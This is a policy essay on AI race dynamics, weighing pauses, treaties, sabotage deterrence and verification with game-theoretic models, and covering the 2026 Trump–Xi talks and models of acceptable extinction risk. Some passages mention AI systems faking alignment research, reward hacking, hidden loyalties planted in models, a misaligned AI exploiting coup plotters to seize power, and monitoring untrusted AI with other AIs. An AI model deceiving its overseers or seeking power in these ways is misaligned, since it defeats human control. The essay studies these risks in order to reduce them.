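An agreement gives people more time to make AI safe than a national lead does, but not unlimited time. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives several reasons to finish the safety work within a decade or two. Arms-control deals often collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Alexander also assumes that China might hide 1.5% of its computing power from inspectors. The AI Futures Project calculates that China would then need somewhat more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive lead. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI easier to build in secret.

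If safety needs 30 years, Plan A is too short as well. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, a contributor to the scenario suggested restricting the supply of computing power more severely, which might provide 15 to 30 years on its own. Another commenter thought humanity could be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to use the extra time to make people more intelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo doubted this could happen soon enough, because he thought raising the whole population's intelligence as much as the commenter wanted would take at least 30 years, and probably more than 60. But he said Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

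### Do researchers need stronger models to make AI safe?

Comparing *N* with *L* assumes that a month of safety research is about equally useful whenever it happens. Many opponents of an early pause reject this. They think researchers learn to align AI mainly by working on powerful models, because they can study those models' failures and use the models to do much of the research. Amodei dismissed the idea of a 2023 pause for much the same reason. On this view, the leader should save its lead for the last and most dangerous stage of development, when each month of research is most useful.

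*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes a version of this strategy that Alexander wants to keep available. The more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, work on making it safe, and release it just before their less careful rivals overtake them. Buterin objects that this amounts to openly trying to dominate the world, because in both cases people who consider themselves "the good guys" speed up a dangerous technology to have it first. Alexander doesn't prefer this strategy to a treaty. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that he still supports a global pause. He opposes relying mainly on careful people quitting AI companies and raising the alarm.

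Plan A accepts part of the argument for stronger models. It lets AI advance until the mid-2030s, when the best systems match top human experts, and then stops increasing their abilities while huge numbers of them work on alignment. If the agreement collapsed early, this approach would have produced much more useful research than a shutdown. But governments might misjudge the danger and let AI become too capable too soon.

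Some evidence suggests that working on stronger models helps. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. Christiano expects the next few generations of models to benefit from better ways to grade their work, and from fixes for reward hacks, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. But this progress is on systems that people can still largely check. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting humans control a superintelligence. He says the remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while they are rapidly improving.

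Nobody has shown that this would work. Alexander points out that researchers would first have to get honest alignment research from AI systems they couldn't yet trust, and which might fake it. Plan A would keep these systems in guarded data centres, have AI systems from other companies and countries watch them, and test the security with deliberately misaligned systems. He admits that none of this would control a true superintelligence, so researchers would have to solve alignment before anyone built one.

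Even if stronger models make safety research much more productive, that isn't an argument for going at full speed. Lifland estimates that in a race, AI would go from automating coding to being able to take over in about a year. Researchers would have very little time to study each new model before the next one replaced it, just when studying them had become most valuable.

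## Does the choice depend on whether rivals would keep an agreement?

If making AI safe takes longer than any country's lead over its rivals, the rivals have to slow down too, and a treaty can slow them only if they keep it. People who agree about the danger often disagree about whether rivals would keep a treaty. That can be enough to lead one person to support a treaty and another to support a race.

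### A game for two countries

Suppose each of two countries chooses either to race to build superintelligence or to hold back. Score a catastrophe as 0 and a safe victory for one's own country as 1. The other outcomes depend on three numbers:

- *d* is the risk of catastrophe if only one country builds superintelligence.
- *D* is the higher risk if both race and cut corners on safety.
- *v* is what a safe victory by the rival is worth, from 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) to 1 (as good as winning).

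If both hold back, each gets 0.8, because they avoid a catastrophe but miss the benefits of superintelligence. A country that builds alone gets 1 − *d* on average, and its rival gets (1 − *d*)*v*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets an average of

$$(1-D)\times\frac{1+v}{2}$$

Now suppose everyone agrees that *d* is 30% and *D* is 40%. The table gives one country's average score.

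| | Rival holds back | Rival races, *v* = 0.5 | Rival races, *v* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Race | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

If the rival holds back, a country does better to hold back too. If the rival races, the best reply depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. A country that puts *v* below 0.75, say at 0.5, should race too. One that puts it above 0.75, say at 0.9, should still hold back and let the rival win, because a second racer would add more danger than the chance of winning is worth.

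With *v* at 0.5, this is an assurance game, in which each country does best to keep an agreement if the other keeps it and to race if the other races. Compared with racing, holding back gains 0.10 if the rival complies and loses 0.10 if it doesn't, so a government should hold back only if it thinks compliance is more than 50% likely. Two advisers who accept the same 30% risk will therefore give opposite advice if one puts the chance of compliance at 60% and the other at 40%.

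A lower risk can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If *d* is 10%, building alone is worth 0.90, more than the 0.80 from mutual restraint. If *D* is 20% and *v* is still 0.5, racing against a racing rival is worth 0.60, while holding back is worth 0.45. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both end up with 0.60 instead of 0.80. An agreement in this case would need penalties as well as reassurance, because each side would cheat even if it were sure that the other would comply.

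The boundary between the two games is at a *d* of 20% because mutual restraint is assumed to be worth 0.8. Someone who valued it at 0.95 would put the boundary at 5%. Higher risks also mean that a government needs less confidence in its rival's compliance. With *d* at 50%, *D* at 60% and *v* at 0.5, it should hold back if it thinks compliance is more than about 14% likely. The size of the risk therefore matters, but over a wide range of risks the right policy still depends on what a government believes about its rival.

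A government also has to guess how dangerous its rival thinks AI is. Suppose officials in one country put *d* at 30% but believe the rival government puts it at 10%. They will expect the rival to race regardless of what their own country does, and with *v* at 0.5 their best reply is to race as well. They might race even while believing that doing so carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. Convincing the rival government of the danger could change these officials' policy without changing their own estimate of it.

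Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach similar conclusions with a more elaborate game. They fix the risk from racing at 15% and treat a pause as safe. They then vary how bad a loss of control would be, how much the winner gains, how far one country is ahead of the other, and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence can be built. Depending on these factors, both countries pause, both race, or they face an assurance game. In a fourth case, called subversion, the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the one behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The incentive to race is strongest when the two are almost level.

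Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper argues that growing fear of AI is making a pause more likely. But the subversion case also supports distrust of treaties, because a leader could sincerely want to pause and correctly expect its rival to cheat.

### How rivalry makes a race more dangerous

A much older model explains why *D* might be higher than *d*. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assumed that every team races and asked how much safety the teams would give up. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works safely with probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes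 a disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, so 1 − *e* plays the same part as *v* in the two-country game. Each team cuts its precautions until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra danger if it does win. When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all settle on a safety level of

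$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity mean less safety. A higher *μ* means more, because skill then counts for more than recklessness. With *μ* set to 1, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
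| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when all teams know one another's capabilities, because the leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.9 ahead runs a 10% risk, while one that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk. A team that didn't know how close its competitor was would react less strongly to a close race.

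This complicates the usual case for openness between rivals. In an assurance game, inspectors who confirm that neither country is racing can keep both cooperating. But if they also reveal that the two countries are almost level, any race that follows could be more reckless if the agreement breaks down. However, every team in the model has to race, so the model can't show whether an agreement would last. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested reducing enmity, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

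### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence using its advocates' own premises. Advocates such as Aschenbrenner assume that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if both assumptions are true, a country that races faces three dangers.

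One is war. A superintelligence that could defeat any military would be able to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The racing country could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand the danger, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. But governments are assumed to be well informed, and a project of that size is unlikely to stay secret. The rival would expect to win only if the race were so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can steal the research keeps up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

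The second danger is losing control of the AI. A country would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very quickly, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement also leaves researchers the least time to develop methods of control, and an AI that could defeat any military could also defeat its builder's.

The third is a concentration of power at home. Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the race could end democracy even if its purpose was to protect it.

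Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to swap the last two numbers, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification can work even if it is far from perfect.

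The argument about war may persuade someone who gives a low p(doom). In the two-country game with *d* at 10%, building alone was worth 0.90, more than mutual restraint, so a country did better by cheating. If there is a 15% chance that the rival responds with a ruinous war, which also scores 0, building alone is worth 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77. Mutual restraint is then the better choice, although AI is no more dangerous.

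The argument is weaker against someone who doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, for instance, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. But in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

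Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational government would race. Suppose the United States estimates a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers a Chinese victory at least as bad as a loss of control, it builds, because holding back is riskier. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, the same government would hold back, even with its 10% estimate unchanged.

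### Deterrence by sabotage

People who don't trust a rival to keep its word can try to ensure it gains nothing by cheating. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose doing this with threats of sabotage. They write that if people let recursive self-improvement run at full speed, "losing control is highly likely and the default". Yet they reject both a voluntary halt and a national AGI project. In their view, armed forces want the capabilities that a halt would prevent, and a treaty without verification would be "toothless" because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They also argue that an American superintelligence project would be easy to see and attack, and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

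Instead, they say, each power should threaten to disable any project that might give a rival dominance or escape human control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government could respond in increasingly serious ways:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data, the weights or the chips, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
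3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. The government threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They regard this standoff as the default because sabotage is much easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

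In the two-country game, sabotage lowers the reward for building alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with *d* at 10%, if a country whose project is wrecked ends up with 0.7 and sabotage succeeds with probability *k*, building alone is worth 0.9 − 0.2*k*. That is less than the value of mutual restraint once *k* is above 50%. Each country then holds back without trusting the other's promises, provided it believes that the other can and will attack.

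Attacks on a rival's AI project could themselves start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country could protect its project from hackers so well that a rival could threaten it only with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to each step, agree not to fortify their data centres, and build them far from cities. These measures would help, but they are agreements between rivals, which sabotage was supposed to make less necessary.

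*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it. It lists as precedents Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The last is a weak precedent, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

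AI may be even harder to judge from outside. Nobody can count it like missiles or aircraft, and Rendall and colleagues describe tests of its abilities as imprecise and often wrong. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The victim of a secret cyberattack might also not know it had been weakened, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. Governments may also have very little time to assess a rival's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues think automated research could fit a decade of progress into a year. Month-old intelligence about a rival would then miss about ten months of progress at today's pace.

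### Would anyone notice a secret project?

A treaty and a threat of sabotage both depend on noticing when a rival cheats. Supporters of each are confident that large construction projects can be detected. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. They also describe chips that could identify which country they are in by timing signals from known points, and that would stop working without regular authorization.

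Hendrycks and colleagues think governments will break treaties that have no force behind them. But Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would rarely be needed, because a country that understood the danger would cheat only if it thought others were cheating. So two people could expect an inspector to find the same evidence and still disagree about whether a treaty would last.

Satellites can find a data centre but can't see what its chips are doing, so a country could do forbidden research in one that everyone knew about. This matters more now than in 2024, when Katzke and Futerman wrote, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and that work can look much like ordinary commercial use. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would also become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

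Inspectors would therefore have to look inside. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals too much about a country's defences. Katzke and Futerman accept that this probably rules out a treaty on AI in general, since armies and civilians use similar systems. They think superintelligence is different, because a project to build it would be distinct from most civilian work and nobody would depend on it yet. That is less convincing if companies build ever stronger models as part of their ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could act as inspectors, reading the code on site and reporting only whether the project complied. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspector.

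Even imperfect inspections could change the best policy. Return to the assurance game with *d* at 30% and *v* at 0.5, where a government should hold back if it thinks compliance is more than 50% likely. Suppose it starts at 40%, and inspectors who never make false accusations find nothing. If they would have caught a secret project 70% of the time, the probability of compliance rises to

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.6\times0.3}\approx 69\%$$

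and the government should hold back. If they would have caught one only 30% of the time, it rises to just 49%, and the government should still race. The distrust of China that American polls find therefore doesn't settle whether a treaty is worth signing. Two people who distrust China equally can disagree because one has more faith in inspectors.

### The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to a treaty, discussed AI in Washington on 24 and 25 September 2026. Neither seemed eager for a slowdown. Ten days earlier, Donald Trump had written that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, while China's foreign ministry had called the American debate "fear-mongering". Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that people in China saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt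 to preserve America's lead. One Hong Kong professor described Amodei's proposal as "self-serving editorializing".

The White House announced that the U.S. and China would hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, open a communication channel for serious incidents, and call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) shows that the two leaders had already agreed in May to hold government talks.

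The United States and China did not agree to slow AI development, and Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that they signed nothing binding on AI. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the incident channel as, for now, little more than an open line between the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Yang also thinks a Cold War hotline is the wrong model and that an early-warning system like those for disease would be more useful, because people all over the world use and adapt AI models, whereas nuclear weapons belong to a few states and sit in known places.

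Both sides said the meeting had eased tensions, but they described AI differently. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and he told reporters that month that whoever wins with AI wins. Asia Times reported that state media and commentators in China had claimed since the summer that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. People who believe this will probably take an American offer of restraint as a sign of weakness, which makes it harder for either country to reassure the other.

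ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much for global competition that joint action is very difficult. The summit is consistent with both that view and more hopeful ones. Two governments that would hold back if they trusted each other might well begin with a hotline, but governments that intended to cheat might also agree to one, because it would require them to give up almost nothing.

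The leaders' statements about the danger may be better evidence. A leader who thinks the risk is small has a reason to race whatever the other country does, and Trump sounded less willing to hold back than Xi. But Xi spoke in general terms, and leaders can easily say things they don't act on. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warned that an American race could provoke a Chinese one. Roussel and colleagues note that sceptics of this view cite a 2025 announcement by Alibaba's chief executive of a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. That was a company's plan, though, and doesn't show what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop.

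Trump and Xi went a little further when they met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and Joe Biden had made a similar commitment in 2024, but it covered only the use of nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, however, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), and the dispute over American restrictions on chip exports remained unresolved.

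The new military commitment would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look the same from outside as one that doesn't. A month earlier, Rendall and colleagues had doubted that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge of launch decisions, since a state that was falling behind might be drawn to automating those decisions.

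## Does the choice depend on which outcomes people think worst?

A government that could tolerate a rival's victory has less reason to race than one that considers it almost as bad as extinction. People disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be, partly because they fear different catastrophes. One is loss of control, in which AI systems kill people or permanently take power from them. Another is lasting tyranny, in which a person, party or company uses obedient AI to rule everyone else. AI could also lead to war, either because states fight over who gets it first or because it makes their weapons more destructive. A single estimate of catastrophic risk may combine all of these.

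### Two people at 30%

Suppose Maya and Tom both put the risk on the current course at 30% and, for simplicity, ignore war. Maya assigns 25 percentage points to loss of control and 5 to lasting tyranny. Tom assigns 5 to loss of control and 25 to tyranny. They agree about what each policy would do:

| Policy | Risk of losing control | Risk of tyranny | Maya's total | Tom's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
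| Current course | Unchanged | Unchanged | 30% | 30% |
| Worldwide halt | Falls by 80% | Rises by 50% | 12.5% | 38.5% |
| Lead for a trusted state | Rises by 20% | Falls by 80% | 31% | 11% |
| Dispersed power | Rises by 50% | Falls by 50% | 40% | 20% |

These effects are made up, but there are reasons for their directions. A halt stops developers from building systems that might escape control, but a dictatorship might cheat and get ahead, or governments might abuse the powers they use to enforce the halt. A lead helps a trusted state fend off dictatorships but gives it a reason to hurry. Dispersing power among many companies and countries makes it harder for any of them to dominate the rest but gives more developers the chance to make a fatal mistake.

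Maya should therefore support the halt and Tom should support the lead, and each should think the other's choice is worse than doing nothing. Tom's choice also depends on how much he trusts the leading state. If he thinks it might turn on its own citizens, and that its lead would therefore cut the risk of tyranny by only 20%, his total under that policy rises to 26% and dispersed power becomes his best option.

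Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wants something like dispersed power. He argued in July 2026 that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions", according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. But he was surprised by how much doom there was in the debate, so he may think loss of control is much less likely than Maya does.

People who mainly fear war have reasons to dislike both a race and a strict halt. A race could provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman describe, and a treaty requiring a halt could start a war if one party accused another of cheating and bombed its data centres. People with this fear might prefer modest steps that ease tension without threatening anyone, such as the American–Chinese incident channel.

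### Would an authoritarian lead be permanent?

The case for keeping democracies ahead is strongest if they could never recover a lost lead. Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warned that if those projects pulled ahead and kept control of their AI, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

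Recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarizes Ord's view that a company one year behind stays about one year behind if progress is steady.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would be leading in, by how much, and for how long. The best model may come from one country in September and the other in October. A country would also need minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers to dominate others with AI. By available estimates, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. The prospect of an overwhelming American lead might prompt China to move against Taiwan before the United States achieved it.

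These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive under steady progress. They are weaker if AI improves so fast that factories and alliances stop mattering. Bauschard answers that in that case nobody should assume the leading country would still control its AI. Amodei allowed for this when he said the Chinese projects would run that risk too. But the rapid improvement that could make a lead permanent also makes AI harder to control, as Katzke and Futerman argued. So Tom's reason for wanting a trusted state to win is strongest in the same circumstances where Maya most fears that the winner would lose control.

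Some people who expect extinction think it hardly matters who wins, because anyone who aligned a superintelligence would use it to give everybody a good life. Others reply that alignment means only that the AI does what its builders want, and that many governments' idea of a perfect society would be terrible for everyone else. In the two-country game, the first group would assign a *v* close to 1 to a rival's safe victory.

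### Could the trusted leader seize power?

A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the head of state. A company could hide a loyalty to its own leaders in systems that the army later adopts. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for hacking, planning and persuasion to themselves until they were strong enough to take over.

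Aschenbrenner wanted a national project to build AGI partly to keep the power of AGI away from chief executives. But a single project gives its leaders a monopoly, and the courts and legislature meant to restrain them might have no comparable AI. A few private companies far ahead of everyone else would pose much the same danger.

One reply is to keep the project but divide control of it. Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, the legislature and courts could use models as strong as the executive's, and the armed forces could buy from several competing suppliers. These safeguards would make a coup harder without giving up the lead. But governments would have to put them in place before anyone was powerful enough to ignore them.

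The danger of a coup also overlaps with the danger of losing control. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily have people check them during a coup. A misaligned AI could exploit this to seize power for itself. If so, safeguards against coups would reduce both risks in Tom's estimate, and he should want them even if he fully supports a national project.

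Fear of a coup can also be a reason to prefer a strict treaty to a loose one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the armed forces, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of coups. He thinks an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid some of these problems, but that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could itself become totalitarian.

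### Would a ban need a surveillance state?

At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He had argued against a voluntary halt the year before. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks's pause would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold. Companies could also keep selling access to their existing models.

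A pause needs more surveillance if smaller computing clusters can break it. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at their typical rate, to reach it in 90 days. A site that size draws tens of megawatts and is hard to hide. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that the biggest data centres were idle. That would intrude on a few companies and hardly anyone else.

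The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the same model would need only about 1,200 chips after three years and 44 after six. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a short pause but much stronger against one lasting decades. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would slow algorithmic progress. They would intrude on researchers, but that is still far from watching everybody.

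A day after the panel, in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) proposed controlling the chips instead of the people. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, and 26 colleagues propose that manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI. The new chips could only run approved models, so a thief or smuggler couldn't use them to develop anything stronger. To cheat, a government would have to hide many existing chips or build new ones in secret, which is very difficult. According to Krueger, governments could locate more than 99.9% of the existing chips.

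That would make surveillance of the public largely unnecessary, but the remaining 0.1% could still matter. If the world had 20 million H100s, 0.1% of them would be 20,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months if one government collected them all. Whoever approved the models would also have a lot of power, because new chips would run only approved models, so Tom would want to know who appoints them.

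### How much risk are AI's benefits worth?

Maya and Tom were comparing only dangers. A halt would also delay or prevent whatever good advanced AI could do, and people who agree about every danger can still disagree about how much that loss matters. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) worked out how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for those benefits.

In the fuller version of his model, society either uses advanced AI or never does. If it uses AI, there is a probability *δ* that everyone dies at once. If they survive, consumption per person grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Let *U*₀ be total human well-being over time without AI, and *U*₁ the total if people use AI and survive. Using it is worthwhile when (1 − *δ*)*U*₁ is greater than *U*₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

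$$\delta^*=1-\frac{U_0}{U_1}$$

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones describes with a number called *γ*. When *γ* is 2, a person's well-being in a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is their consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Death scores 0. The average American scores 6, which Jones chose to match evidence that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it. Doubling consumption raises the score only to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

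With the rest of Jones's assumptions, *U*₀ comes to about 325 and *U*₁ to about 342 per person, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, *U*₁ rises to about 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%. Longer life makes such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

So two people who both put the risk at 20% and share Jones's other assumptions should disagree about using AI if one expects it only to make people richer and the other expects it to double their lifespans. A different *γ* can have the same effect. If *γ* is close to 1, the value of extra wealth has no practical ceiling, and a risk of up to 35% is acceptable even if nobody lives longer.

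These limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In his model, a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the first is much worse and would accept less risk.

### Whose lives count?

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if only people alive today count. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If it raised the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would give that person more expected years than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%.

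But waiting may be better than either. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research continues. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The best time to wait is then

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

or no time at all if this is negative. With a starting risk of 30% that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about four and a half years and a launch at a risk of about 19%. If the risk falls by only a hundredth each year, it gives no wait, because too many people would die before the launch became much safer.

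The simple formula probably makes waiting look too harmful. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, chosen to give an average of 40 more years of life. The current rate is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, since most people alive now will die much later. At that rate, the calculated wait rises from four and a half years to about 15. The best wait is somewhere in between, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

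In Bostrom's more elaborate models, which account for how much more researchers may learn once they can study a finished system, the best course is often to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He also notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that the race could kill him before he reaches 65, so someone can object to the argument without appealing to future generations.

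In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper's calculation as a general argument for speed, though it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but thought it might be part of a better one. The paper doesn't recommend a policy, and it lists many ways a pause could backfire.

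Counting future generations greatly lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a delay. If superintelligence would prevent every death, delaying it by a year means about 62 million more deaths, or about 0.75% of people now alive. If only people now alive count, the delay saves lives overall when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If humanity's future could contain another ten trillion people and they count equally, a cut of about 0.0006 points is enough. In 2003, Bostrom himself argued for counting future generations, and said that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

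That doesn't justify waiting forever, since other dangers could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those dangers against the one-time risk of launching superintelligence. In this model, humanity should wait as long as each year of delay cuts AI risk by a larger fraction than the yearly chance of destruction from other causes. If that chance were 0.1%, humanity should wait until another year would cut AI risk by only a thousandth of its current level. Binder still found that accepting a final risk of a few percent could easily be rational, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept more.

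Caring about the future can even make someone accept more risk from AI. In Jones's scenario where AI brings infinite wealth at once, giving future people more weight lowered the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% with a *γ* of 2. But when AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. That result assumes future people couldn't also get those longer lives if AI were delayed until it was safer, as most supporters of a pause want.

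### Which disagreements are moral?

Much of the disagreement between Maya and Tom is factual. Their estimates could move closer together with better evidence about how fast AI improves itself, whether auditors can find hidden loyalties, and how many chips a cheater would need. Whether AI would double lifespans is also a question of fact, though nobody can answer it yet.

Suppose the evidence led them both to put 15 points on loss of control and 15 on tyranny. With the effects in the earlier table, the total risk would be 25.5% under a halt and 21% under a trusted state's lead, so if both outcomes are equally bad, they should choose the lead. But suppose Maya thinks tyranny is half as bad as everyone dying. If tyranny counts at half weight, the weighted risk is 14.25 under a halt and 19.5 under the lead, so she should still choose the halt. They would then agree about every probability and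 disagree only on the moral question of how bad tyranny is compared with everyone dying.

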